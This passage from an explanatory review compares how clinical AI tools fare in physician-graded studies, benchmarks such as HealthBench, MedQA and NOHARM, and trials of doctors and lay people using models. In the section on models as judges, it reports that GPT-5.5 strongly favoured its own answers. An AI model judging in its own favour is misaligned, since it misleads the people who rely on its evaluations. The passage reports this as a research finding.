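Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the reverse result. They used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, and 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabeled answers in their own specialty. The main measure is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost:

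| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 points | +29.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 points | −13.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 points | +3.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 points | −19.4 points |

OpenEvidence helped run the study. It emailed 12,000 physicians. About 1% of them completed the evaluation, and roughly half of those had an OpenEvidence account. None of the authors works for the company, and the statistician who analyzed the results didn't know which system was which. OpenEvidence also won among physicians without an account, but by a smaller margin.

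The two studies differ most obviously in where their questions came from. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU questions came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. In each study, the kind of tool that did better was the kind the doctors had been using when they asked their questions. People may ask a search engine for medical evidence different questions than they ask a chatbot, so each result could be right for the users of that kind of tool.

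The type of grading may matter just as much. When physicians in Feng and colleagues' study compared answers to HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence led by 14.1 points on accuracy. AI judges using rubrics had ranked it last on questions from the same benchmark. The versions and methods differ, but the contrast is a reason to be wary of relying on HealthBench rankings.

Feng and colleagues also had the general models judge the same pairs of answers. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the other systems. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its rankings were slightly negatively correlated with the physicians'. Combining the three models' judgments didn't improve agreement with the physicians. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) likewise reports that leading models used as judges often disagree with physicians and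 with each other, but that training a judge on a small number of physicians' ratings makes its scores agree with theirs.

GPT-5.5 ranked last even though OpenAI's models are usually at or near the top on MedQA, which is a reason for caution about exam rankings. Its answers were the shorter ones in 83% of comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers higher for accuracy and completeness. MedQA was unlikely to predict this order because it is saturated and gives no credit for a full explanation.

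### What an answer leaves out

NOHARM, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network, counts harmful errors. Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* that the team tested each system on 1,100 real clinical cases and collected about 13,000 annotations from physicians. Doximity Ask, an assistant for doctors, came first. The other systems included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and OpenEvidence, which is also an assistant for doctors.

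Across all the systems, 76.6% of harmful errors were omissions of something the patient needed. A multiple-choice exam can hardly detect this kind of error. A model that picks hydrochlorothiazide for the lithium patient gets full marks, but if asked what to do for her, it might explain the drug interaction correctly and omit that she needs her lithium level and kidney function checked today.

The 76.6% is the share of harmful errors that were omissions, so it doesn't show how often the systems made harmful errors. It does suggest that developers should look for omissions. A doctor who checks an answer only for false statements will miss most of the harmful errors.

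OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, disputes Doximity's first place and says a rigorous study would not allow retests on request. His objection affects the ranking more than the finding about omissions, which applied to every system. NOHARM also found that doctors with AI gave better care than doctors without it, which is at least as important as the ranking.

### Doctors working with a model

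How much a model's skill benefits a patient depends on how the doctor uses it. Brodeur and colleagues took some of their comparison scores from two earlier experiments, in which physicians worked either with GPT-4 or with their usual resources. One was the randomized trial *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, with 92 physicians. The figures are medians.

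| Cases | Usual resources | Physicians with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six cases | 74% | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Management, five cases | 34% | 41% | 42% | 89% |

On diagnosis, GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than physicians working without it, but access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only 2 points. On management, physicians with GPT-4 scored 7 points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

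Xing interprets the management result as a sign that doctors may unconsciously defer to the model. Matching averages are weak evidence for that, because the doctors and the model could have earned their points on different items. The diagnosis result is also evidence against deference, since the physicians would have scored higher, at about 92%, if they had copied GPT-4's answers. They seem either to have ignored good advice or not to have received it because of how they asked.

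o1-preview's 89% on management leaves far more room for a doctor to benefit than GPT-4's 42% did. But Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview alone, so nobody can read off their results how much of that a doctor would pick up. NOHARM's finding that AI improved doctors' care is encouraging on this point, as it comes from a time when much stronger models were available.

### Members of the public working with a model

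The loss is larger when the user has no medical training. In a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read everyday medical scenarios, then said what might be wrong and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

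| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The conversations suggest that users often left out details the model needed, and that when the model did mention a relevant condition, they often failed to include it in their answer.

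Working alone, the models could identify the conditions, but users working with them scored about 60 points lower. The models were mediocre at recommending what to do next even on their own, so better models could help there directly. For a worried person at home, knowing what to do next is probably more useful than knowing the condition.

The participants were role-playing. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully and read the reply more carefully, or might be too frightened to do either. All three models also predate reasoning models, so the trial can't show how well people would do with GPT-5 or Claude Fable 5.

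More medical knowledge could hardly have improved the first result, however. The model alone already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so knowing more could add at most 5 points, while its users scored 60 points lower than it did. A newer model would have to handle the conversation better, by asking for missing details and making the main point hard to overlook. MedQA measures neither skill, though consultation tests such as *KlinikeBench* cover asking for missing details.
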